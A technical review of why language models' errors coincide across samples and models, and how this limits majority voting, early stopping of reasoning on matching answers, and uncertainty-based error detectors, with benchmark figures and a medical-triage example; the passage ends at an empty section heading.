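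None of the rules consistently beat a single sample. On 100 factual questions from the BoolQ dataset, voting raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left GPT-oss-120B at 80% and Qwen3-235B at 70%. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every rule did about as well as flipping a coin. With so few questions, the margins of error are around ten percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. Althoubi found a similar result on 1,171 problems. Weighting votes by various signals of confidence did not do significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

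On Com2Sense, a set of common-sense questions, voting appeared to lower accuracy sharply. GPT-oss-20B scored 62.5% with a single sample and 38.9% with the vote, and two other models fell by similar amounts. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. For the vote to score that much lower, an average of at least 38% of the samples must have been right on the questions the vote got wrong. Votes that close would often change from one run to the next, but the winning answer on Com2Sense changed in only 1.5% of cases between the two temperatures. A difference in scoring is a more likely explanation than shared misconceptions.

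The models did worst on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Single samples were right 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The exam includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so low scores are expected. But this experiment used different models, and they mostly failed in the same way.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most frequent answer in only 2.9% of 1,575 combinations of model and question. A system that raises the temperature to check an answer will therefore usually get the same answer again.

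Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also drew 200 samples on each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 128 from AIME. On the MATH problems where a model's most frequent answer was wrong, that answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the model's wrong samples. On the AIME problems where this happened, it accounted for 20% to 63%. Some of this concentration comes from selecting problems where a wrong answer had already won the vote. The comparison between models is less affected by this selection. When several models got the same MATH question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, which would rarely happen by chance when the answer can be any number or expression.

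### Why errors coincide

Repeated samples share errors because they come from the same model, whose most likely answer may be wrong.

Different models share errors because they learn from much of the same text. A misconception common on the internet is likely to be common in every large training set. Developers also train their models toward similar goals, and some train them on the outputs of other companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between accurate models. This last overlap is likely because the questions that accurate models still miss are those with a plausible wrong answer.

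In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Models may also agree for reasons other than shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet the choices of some pairs of models correlated at up to 0.35. The researchers attribute this to biases that models acquire from similar designs and training. A habit as simple as picking a letter that appears in the string might also contribute. The experiment shows that models can respond similarly to meaningless details, but it doesn't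 show how many errors on real questions arise this way.

### How much a second model adds

Shared errors reduce the value of additional votes. If k models have an average correlation of r between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models acting as judges, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors had been independent.

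Adding many more models does not remove these cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have been right on those problems. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, which shows that pairwise correlations can understate how often every model fails at once. All the models tested also failed together on 12.7% of GPQA questions asked without answer options. Chen counted any failure, whether or not the wrong answers matched, so the rate of wrong consensus (unanimous agreement on one wrong answer) would be lower.

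A common precaution is to get a second opinion from a different developer's model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept it with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). With p at 20% and r at 0.36, this is 9.8%. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, while reducing p to 10% and keeping r at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

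The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured them within and between model families using small classifiers that infer each model's verdict from its internal activations. The actual rate at which both models accepted a false claim was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of classifier, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. In choosing a second model, accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

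Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction. The models answered separately in these tests, so none of the overlap came from one model persuading another, as can happen in a debate.

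### Long documents

A model can also repeat an error because it misses the same part of a long text every time. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (2024), Byerly and Khashabi tested eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on summarizing long documents and answering questions about them. Combining eight samples significantly improved results in only three of 56 pairings of model and task.

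Only one of the seven tasks used a majority vote. On the other six, GPT-4o picked the best of the eight responses. The experiment also compared samples at a temperature of 1.0 with a single greedy response, so the higher temperature may account for some of the lost accuracy.

In a second experiment, Byerly and Khashabi isolated the effect of position by giving models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents and moving the one that contained the answer. Models answered best when that document was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. When they had to name the document, their accuracy fell steadily as it moved later in the set. When it was at the end of a set of 30, all eight samples failed to identify it in nearly 60% of cases. In one example, seven of the eight samples relied on the first document when the answer was in the last.

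Voting can't recover an answer that appears in none of the samples, and doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised question-answering accuracy by less than one percentage point. A triage system that reads long medical records could have the same problem if the model regularly overlooks a test result in the middle of a record. The models tested are now old, and the texts were only about 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long, so these figures don't show how often current models miss information in longer records.

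### Where agreement helps

Voting works well when wrong answers differ from one another, as they often do in mathematics, where a miscalculation can produce many different results. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question matched 77% of the time on GPQA, which has four options, but only 26% of the time on AIME. Wang and colleagues obtained their large gains on GSM8K with a plain vote and no checker. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that drawing many samples succeeds in mathematics because a checker can discard the wrong ones, but the GSM8K result shows that this cannot be the full explanation.

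Althoubi's results also show why more concentrated errors need not make a system worse. The Qwen3 models got fewer than half of their eight samples right on 37% of problems with reasoning off, and on 14% with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the remaining errors matched more often, but a wrong answer could win the vote on far fewer problems. On problems that a model mostly got right, the vote turned a right answer into a wrong one at most 0.2% of the time.

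Agreement was also a good guide to which answers were right. Across the Qwen3 models, with reasoning on or off, the AUROC of agreement was between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 and between 0.81 and 0.89 on the other four benchmarks. A system could reasonably use agreement to decide which answers to check first, but it would still need another method to catch unanimous wrong answers.

Voting over repeated answers can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on many individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples on each GPQA question from two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

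These results are compatible because most of the losses are smaller than the gains. If the right answer has a probability of 10% and one wrong answer has most of the rest, voting lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points. If the right answer has 45% and the rest is split evenly among the wrong answers, voting can raise accuracy by 50 points or more. The higher average doesn't help a patient whose case is one where voting lowers accuracy. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, Bahuguna found that Qwen's most frequent answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

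### What benchmarks cannot show about real use

The rate of unanimous errors depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose 95% of a system's unanimous answers are to easy questions and 1% of those are wrong, while the other 5% are to hard questions and 48% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is then 3.4%, and the hard questions cause about 70% of the errors. If the share of hard questions doubles to 10%, the error rate rises to 5.7%, even though the model has not changed. Benchmark creators choose difficult questions, so their mix is a poor guide to what a hospital or law firm will receive.

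Benchmark questions also contain the information needed to answer them, and most of these tests supply a short list of options or expect a single number. A patient writing to a model may leave out the most important symptom. Every sample can then agree on advice that fits the message but is wrong for the patient, and a benchmark that grades answers against the written question would count that advice as correct.

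## Experiments on cutting reasoning short when the answer stops changing

The experiments above compared separate attempts at the same question. A system can also check for agreement within a single attempt, by repeatedly asking the model for its answer as it reasons and stopping the reasoning once several answers in a row match. These answers come from the same chain of reasoning, so they are not independent votes, and the guarantees for voting do not apply to them. On harder mathematics problems, systems that relied only on matching answers often stopped before the model had corrected itself.

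### Why stopping early looks safe

Reasoning models often keep writing after reaching their final answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five open models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after that point. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, asked a model for its answer after every sentence of its reasoning. On mathematics problems, the answer typically stopped changing about 60% of the way through.

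Both figures rely on hindsight, because researchers can identify the last change of answer only once the chain is finished. A system deciding whether to stop has only the text so far, which doesn't show whether the current answer is final or will change a few hundred tokens later.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, proposed a measure of agreement called CertaIndex. Every 64 tokens, their software adds the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and a prompt for the final answer. It records the answer, deletes the added text and resumes the reasoning. CertaIndex is the share of the last few recorded answers that match the newest one, and the software stops the reasoning when this share reaches a threshold. Answers containing words such as "wait" or "hmm" do not count.

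On three sets of mathematics problems, cutting reasoning short when the answer stopped changing reduced token use by 11% to 29% at the same accuracy. The paper also reports reductions of up to 50%, but for methods that run several chains of reasoning and compare their answers, which is closer to ordinary voting.

Fu and colleagues prove that stopping on stable readings gives nearly the same answers as full reasoning, assuming that the model's output probabilities eventually settle and that a long enough stable stretch means they have. To keep the difference within ten percentage points, their formula requires hundreds of readings, ignoring constant factors. The released software stops after three by default, so the proof gives little assurance when an answer stays the same for ten readings and then changes.

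Liu and Wang tested a similar rule, which stops the reasoning when a set number of successive sentences lead to the same answer. On simple factual questions, it cut tokens by 21% to 45% and slightly raised the accuracy of all five models. On harder problems, it reduced the accuracy of QwQ-32B from 98% to 59% on the MATH-500 competition problems and from 77% to 20% on AIME, and every model lost at least 23 points on MATH-500. The paper's abstract, which covers three methods together, reports "little or no accuracy drop".

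Another of their methods did much better. They trained a small network on the model's internal activations to recognize the point after which the answer would not change. With QwQ-32B, it saved 32% of the tokens on MATH-500 and lowered the score by five points. Its training examples came from finished chains, so it could learn from whether the answer changed later, which the simple rule has no information about.

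### Answers that the model later abandoned

Mo and colleagues made sure that querying the model for an answer could not affect its reasoning. They generated one complete reasoning chain for each problem, then ran the queries on copies cut off at different points, so every stopping rule was tested on the same chains. The main tests used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on problems from MATH-500 and the AMC and AIME competitions. The token totals included the tokens generated in answer to the queries.

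One rule stopped a chain of reasoning once three successive readings of the model's current answer matched. On MATH-500, it stopped 1,477 of the DeepSeek model's 1,500 chains. The answers it returned were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same chains were allowed to finish. In nearly half of the 1,500 chains, the model later dropped an answer on which three successive readings had agreed.

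A wrong answer can persist much longer than in the problem described earlier, where the reading was 37 ten times in a row before the chain reached 46. On a trigonometry problem, the model answered 0 to the first 27 queries, through token 1,728, and eventually reached the correct −24/25. On another problem, which asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, every reading was the letter D for more than two thirds of the chain, although the problem had no lettered options.

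Requiring more matching readings makes premature stops rarer but removes most of the saving. In the figures below, the queries are 128 tokens apart and all the readings in the window must match.

| Matching readings required | Share of stops on an answer later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
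| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

With a window of 12, the rule stopped the model's reasoning 2,045 times, and 216 of those stops (10.6%) were on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of them, the system returned a wrong answer when the model would later have reached the right one. In 45, it returned one wrong answer in place of another. In the other 16, it kept a right answer that the model would later have replaced with a wrong one.

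Some of this imbalance is unavoidable. Chains that finished within the length limit ended on the right answer 93% of the time, so a later change was far more likely to be a correction than a new mistake. The count also leaves out chains that reached the limit. Counting those as wrong raises the number of right answers saved by stopping from 16 to 57, still well below 155.

### What an early answer represents

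If a model has settled on an answer, the wording of the query should hardly matter. Mo and colleagues tested this by querying the same unfinished chain of reasoning with two different wordings. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither wording was noticeably more accurate overall. Many early answers therefore depended on the query's wording, and the model gave them only because it was asked for an answer.

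Two annotators also labeled 134 cases in which the readings agreed on a wrong answer. The model had settled on that answer in only 24.6% of them. It had not reached a conclusion in 56.7%, where the reading was a guess, a placeholder or an intermediate result. The remaining 18.7% were artifacts of the query's format, like the letter D. These labels come from one exploratory run with one model and a short window, where unsettled answers are most common, so the proportions could be quite different in other setups.

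*The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) provides separate evidence that forced answers are unreliable. Wang and Zhu cut reasoning chains off after the first 10% and compared an immediate forced answer with eight free continuations of the same text. With Qwen3-32B, at least six of the eight continuations reached the right answer on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was right on only 34%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model tested, the two figures were 92% and 22%. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, Qwen3-32B gave 50 when forced and the correct −50 in all eight continuations.

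Wang and Zhu therefore stop the original chain when the continuations agree and return their majority answer. They report that 63 of 2,912 high-agreement cases (2.2%) were wrong. The error rate in use is hard to predict because the paper's formula for agreement counts the correct continuations, which cannot be identified in a working system. The reported 70% to 78% reduction in tokens also leaves out the eight continuations, so the method can return an answer sooner but may not use fewer tokens overall. If the first tenth of the chain contains a misreading of the question, all eight continuations start from it.

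### A search through 3,520 rules

Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the agreement rule to see whether better settings could have avoided these failures. They varied the number of readings from 1 to 30, the share that had to match, the spacing of the queries, the minimum length of reasoning, and how the rule treated malformed or hesitant answers.

They set three acceptance gates in advance and recorded them in their own repository rather than with an outside registry. To pass the strictest gate, a rule had to save at least 10% of the tokens and lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy. The middle gate required a saving of at least 20% with a loss of at most 2 points, and the loosest required at least 30% with at most 3.5 points. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 test conditions, which combined two models, three benchmarks and three random seeds.

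No rule passed any of the gates. Only 40 rules kept the loss within one point, and the best of these saved 0.2% of the tokens. The smallest loss among rules that saved 10% was 2.7 points, and among those that saved 30% it was 11.8.

The complete failure depends partly on how the researchers averaged their results. They gave all 18 conditions equal weight, although each AIME condition had only six problems. Changing one answer in one of those conditions moved the overall average by 0.9 points, nearly as much as the strictest gate allowed. When they weighted every problem equally, the best rule within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. On a separate set of training problems, 478 rules had passed the strictest gate.

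The trade-off between accuracy and savings is better established than the count of zero. The rules' losses on a further set of test problems had a correlation of 0.98 with their losses on the problems used for the gates.

Tests of CertaIndex conflict. Fu and colleagues found savings without a loss of accuracy. Mo and colleagues reran its default rule on their stored chains and lost 56 to 70 points of accuracy while saving 77% to 90% of the tokens. In a rerun by Min and colleagues, three models lost 2 to 12 points. Fu and colleagues report results on the same three benchmarks as Mo and colleagues, although Mo and colleagues suggest that the original tests were easier. The number of matching readings required probably explains part of the difference. In Mo and colleagues' rerun, raising it from three to eight cut the average loss from 63 points to 32. None of the papers isolates the cause of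 the rest.

### Reading confidence and repetition

Stopping early can work better when the system uses information besides whether the answer has stopped changing. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEER, a method that looks for words such as "Wait" that often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. At each one, DEER prompts the model for a trial answer and averages the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94, the average is 0.97. With a threshold of 0.99, that average is too low to stop, so the reasoning would continue.

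Yang and colleagues reported that DEER shortened reasoning by 30% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Part of the accuracy gain may come from a weak baseline. Without early stopping, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 27% of the AIME problems and wrote about 3,800 tokens on each. In Liu and Wang's tests, the same model solved 57% and wrote about 10,800 tokens on each. A length limit probably cut off many of the baseline runs in the DEER tests, which would make stopping early look better than it is.

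Even when Mo and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 tokens on AIME, DEER passed all three of their gates. At the strictest gate, it lost 0.3 points of accuracy and saved 28% of the tokens. Among agreement rules with similar savings, the one that lost the least accuracy lost about 6 points. DEER also passed on two models that the researchers had not used to choose its thresholds. However, it needs a threshold higher than 0.90, because at 0.90 it lost 11.4 points.

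DEER measures confidence instead of agreement, and it measures at its own boundaries instead of at regular intervals, so Mo and colleagues changed one at a time. With a loss of at most one point, measuring agreement saved 0.2% at regular intervals and 3.9% at DEER's boundaries. Measuring confidence saved 13.9% at regular intervals and 28.3% at the boundaries. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from using confidence.

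PUMA, a method from Min and colleagues, uses a small model to compare each reasoning step with the one before it and flag steps that add nothing new. It prompts the reasoning model for an answer only at flagged steps. It stops the reasoning if the answers at two flagged steps match, the first answer's confidence is above 0.98, and the second's is no more than 0.03 lower. A separate rule ends long chains that keep repeating themselves without meeting these conditions.

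Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA used 26% fewer tokens with almost no change in average accuracy. Min and colleagues also reran the other methods on the same problems. In their results for three of the models, a negative saving means the queries used more tokens than early stopping saved.

| Method | DeepSeek 7B: accuracy (saving) | Nemotron 8B: accuracy (saving) | Qwen3 30B: accuracy (saving) |
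|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Answer convergence | 35.1% (82%) | 21.9% (84%) | 23.2% (91%) |
| CertaIndex | 45.9% (37%) | 58.3% (−5%) | 79.7% (3%) |
| DEER | 57.9% (22%) | 61.2% (−31%) | 81.3% (22%) |
| PUMA | 60.2% (36%) | 64.7% (20%) | 82.5% (28%) |

PUMA's small gains in accuracy are probably due to chance. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, so the equivalent of solving three more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems accounts for 2.0 of the 2.2 points gained by the DeepSeek model. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points for the three models in the table.

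Matching answers do contribute to PUMA's results. When Min and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model, accuracy fell by 2.9 points without the requirement that answers match, 4.1 without the repetition check, and 6.5 without the confidence threshold. Mo and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to agreement used alone.

### Certifying a limit on lost answers

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) certifies a limit on how many right answers a system may lose. DEER and PUMA set no such limit. A right answer counts as lost if full reasoning would have reached it but the shortened reasoning does not. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B had to work out a person's age in ten years. Successive readings of its answer were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109, and the correct answer was 109. A rule that required only two matching readings would have stopped at 99 and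 lost the right answer.

The certification uses Learn-then-Test, a general statistical procedure. The operator lists possible stopping rules from most cautious to most aggressive, then tests them in that order on questions with known answers. Suppose the limit on the loss rate is 5% and there are 250 questions. A rule with a true loss rate of 5% would lose six or fewer questions only 3.1% of the time, so a rule passes if it loses six or fewer. The chance of losing seven or fewer is 6.5%, so a rule that loses seven fails and testing ends. Because the order is fixed and testing ends at the first failure, the chance of certifying any unsafe rule stays below 5%. The operator then uses whichever passing rule needs the least computation. Even a rule that loses no questions must be tested on at least 59 to pass.

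Dong and colleagues compared certified rules with a simpler policy that cuts off every chain after the same number of tokens. At a 5% limit, stopping on matching answers saved less than this fixed cutoff in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. Readings sometimes agree on a wrong answer that full reasoning would correct, so a safe rule must require so much agreement that it rarely stops early. A policy that chose among four single signals, including confidence and agreement, also saved less than the fixed cutoff in 13 of the 15 combinations.

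A trained rule combined confidence, the stability of the answer, the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words such as "wait". With Qwen3 models on free-form mathematics, it saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed cutoff, but on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it saved 4 to 14 points less.

The certified limit holds only for questions like those used in the test. When Dong and colleagues applied policies certified on one task to another, the fixed cutoff and the trained rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed cutoff certified on grade-school arithmetic lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500. Recertifying the policies on the new task brought the average loss below 5% in every pair.

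The limit is also relative to full reasoning, so it does not cover questions that full reasoning gets wrong. On MMLU-Pro, full reasoning with Qwen3-8B was wrong on 24% of the questions. A policy that lost another 5% would meet the limit and be wrong on up to 29%. If a triage assistant's full reasoning wrongly sends the asthma patient to a doctor within two days, stopping early with the same advice does not count as a loss. The rule is even trained to treat stopping on such questions as safe, because full reasoning would not have given the right answer.

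The limit also doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. If 4% of patients need an emergency department, a policy could get every one of those cases wrong and still meet a 5% limit. A hospital could certify a separate limit for emergencies, but it would need at least 59 emergency cases with known answers. To check that a limit holds in use, the operator has to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of cases whose correct answers are known, because a system that stops early never produces the answers that full reasoning would have given.

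### How far the results extend

Most of these experiments used competition mathematics and other questions with short answers that a program can grade. Min and colleagues also tried PUMA on programming and on questions about images, where it lost at most 1.5 points. None of the experiments tested advice to patients. A model choosing among four levels of urgency has fewer possible answers than one solving a mathematics problem, so its early guesses may match more often by chance.

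Most of the models tested were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, well behind the best current systems. Larger models may settle on their answers sooner. When Mo and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model, a few agreement rules passed the two looser gates but not the strictest one. All of these methods need access to the unfinished reasoning. A hospital that receives only final answers from a provider could not apply them itself, and it might not know whether the provider stops the reasoning early.

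## Experiments on detecting errors that a model repeats

A rule that stops when answers match cannot flag an error that the model makes every time. Other signals might, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words or its internal activations. In the main experiment on repeated errors, a detector that measures disagreement did about as well as guessing. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations did best, and adding a second model improved them, but repeated errors were still harder to catch than scattered ones.

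### Four kinds of detector

Each detector gives an answer a suspicion score, and the system flags answers that score above some threshold.

**Token probability.** Like the early-stopping method DEER, this detector uses the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens, but it averages their logarithms. A low average suggests that the answer may be wrong. But a model that repeats an answer in every sample probably gives that answer's tokens high probabilities, whether the answer is right or wrong.

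**P(True).** The system shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "true" from the model's output. A model that has learned a misconception may also rate it as true.

To compute **semantic entropy**, the system draws several samples, often ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. A small language model groups two answers together if each implies the other, so "See a doctor tomorrow" and "get an appointment within a day" would go in one group. If p_c is the share of samples in group c, the semantic entropy is H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

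If five of ten samples recommend a doctor's visit within two days, three recommend the emergency department and two recommend staying at home, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. If all ten recommend the visit, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The formula does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so ten matching wrong answers also have an entropy of zero.

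**Hidden-state classifiers.** As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. Researchers label a set of answers as right or wrong, record the activations at each answer's last token, and train a small network to predict the label from them. Once trained, the classifier needs only one answer per question. But it requires labeled examples and access to the model's internals, and a hospital that buys answers from a provider usually lacks that access.

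### Testing the detectors on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues compared all four on errors that a model repeats. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer (the one it gives at temperature zero) and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

The temperature affects this count. In the earlier example of two tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the probability of the more likely token from 80% to about 94%. This raises the chance that all 15 samples give that token from 3.5% to 40%. At a higher temperature, the samples would therefore disagree on some of the errors in this category.

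The researchers counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors did not become rarer. These totals do not show whether large models make the same self-consistent errors as small ones. A larger model might correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors but consistently give a wrong answer to other questions, on which the smaller model's answers had varied.

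To compare the detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and subject. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right answers. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on both subjects.

| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
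|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the other subject | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the same subject | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses almost entirely because of how the self-consistent set is defined. Every wrong answer in the set has an entropy of about zero, so it can only tie with a right answer or look less suspect than one. If 80% of the right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is 0.40. Scores slightly above 0.5 can still occur if the detector draws ten fresh samples and one of them differs.

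The results for the other detectors are more informative because those detectors do not fail by definition. Hidden-state classifiers' performance fell the least, but they still ranked a repeated error below a right answer 14% to 25% of the time when trained on the same subject. They did worse when trained on one subject and tested on the other. A hospital that trained a classifier on respiratory cases could not assume that it would work as well on heart patients.

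A detector's overall score depends on the mix of errors. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of about 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If a quarter of a model's errors are self-consistent, the overall AUROC is about 0.78, and if three quarters are, it is about 0.57. The detector's score can therefore fall as models improve, because the errors it catches become rarer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that more often admit they do not know. Their remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which uncertainty signals are least able to detect.

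### Other tests of hidden-state classifiers

Hidden-state classifiers have done well elsewhere, though the tests did not separate repeated errors from scattered ones. On 200 problems answered by Qwen2.5-3B, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a hidden-state classifier, 0.82 for agreement among five samples and 0.72 for P(True). Results for the same kind of classifier varied between models, with an AUROC of 0.98 on a model with 72 billion parameters, 0.76 on one with 14 billion and only 0.67 on one with 7 billion.

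High scores can also come from flaws in the test questions. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six collections of right and wrong answers. In four of these, the prompt contained both the correct and the false answer, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in wording. On one of the four, a program that only compared the two texts scored 0.98 without access to the model. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing answers that the models had generated themselves.

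Of the other two collections, HaluBench covers questions from several fields. Two hidden-state classifiers scored up to 0.91 on it, while detectors not trained on labeled answers stayed near 0.5. On RAGTruth, where a model writes answers from supplied passages, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu held out about 100 of the 500 examples in each collection for testing, which is too few to rule out a weak signal. Still, a triage system that reads patients' records is more like RAGTruth than a trivia quiz, because it also works from supplied text.

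A classifier that scores well alone may also add little to a system that already uses other signals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several signals from the model's output, then measured the effect of adding hidden states. Detection improved, but a hidden-state classifier that did well alone did not necessarily improve it much.

### Adding a second model

Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model read the first one's answer. The second model processes the question and the answer once, without generating its own answer, and a separate classifier uses that model's activations to estimate the chance of an error. The combined score is (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V, where s_M comes from the model that wrote the answer, s_V comes from the model that read it, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If s_M is 0.3, s_V is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined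 score is 0.55. The researchers chose the λ that worked best on a separate set of labeled answers.

Adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test. The gain averaged 0.06 for classifiers trained on the same subject, whose scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.93, and 0.08 for classifiers trained on the other subject.

The score depended on the choice of second model. For answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to science questions, the classifier on its own activations scored 0.825. Adding a second model raised this to 0.836 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.845 with a Llama of the same size, and 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the combined detector scored 0.869, but the best λ was 1, so it did not use the original model's activations. Although the experiment did not test this directly, it suggests that a hospital could train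 a classifier on a large open model that reads a closed model's answers, since the open model needs only their text.

Some methods that use a second model need no labeled answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. When Llama-3-8B output 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, Qwen2.5-7B assigned that year a low probability. The score is the second model's perplexity on the answer, exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t), where p_t is the probability it assigns to token t and T is the number of tokens. An average probability of about 0.9 per token gives a perplexity of 1.1, and 0.05 gives 20.

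On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. It failed when the two models lacked the same knowledge. In one pairing on trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the first model's own uncertainty.

Gorbett and Jana often got better results with a simpler check. They had the second model answer the question and looked at whether the two answers matched. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, this scored 0.90, compared with 0.62 for perplexity and 0.73 for semantic entropy. However, the comparison used pairs in which the second model was more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. In one pair, the first model solved 37% of the problems and the second 90%, so a system with access to the second model could return its answers instead.

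*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. It measured uncertainty as one minus the average similarity in meaning between a model's answers and the other models' answers. Both methods used ten samples, either two from each of the five models or all ten from one. Using several models gave a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, with a gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

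The method also helped with larger commercial models. On short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models that have since been superseded. It works best when a question has one correct answer that models phrase similarly. On summarization, where good answers differ, disagreement is a weak sign of error.

### Do different models repeat the same errors?

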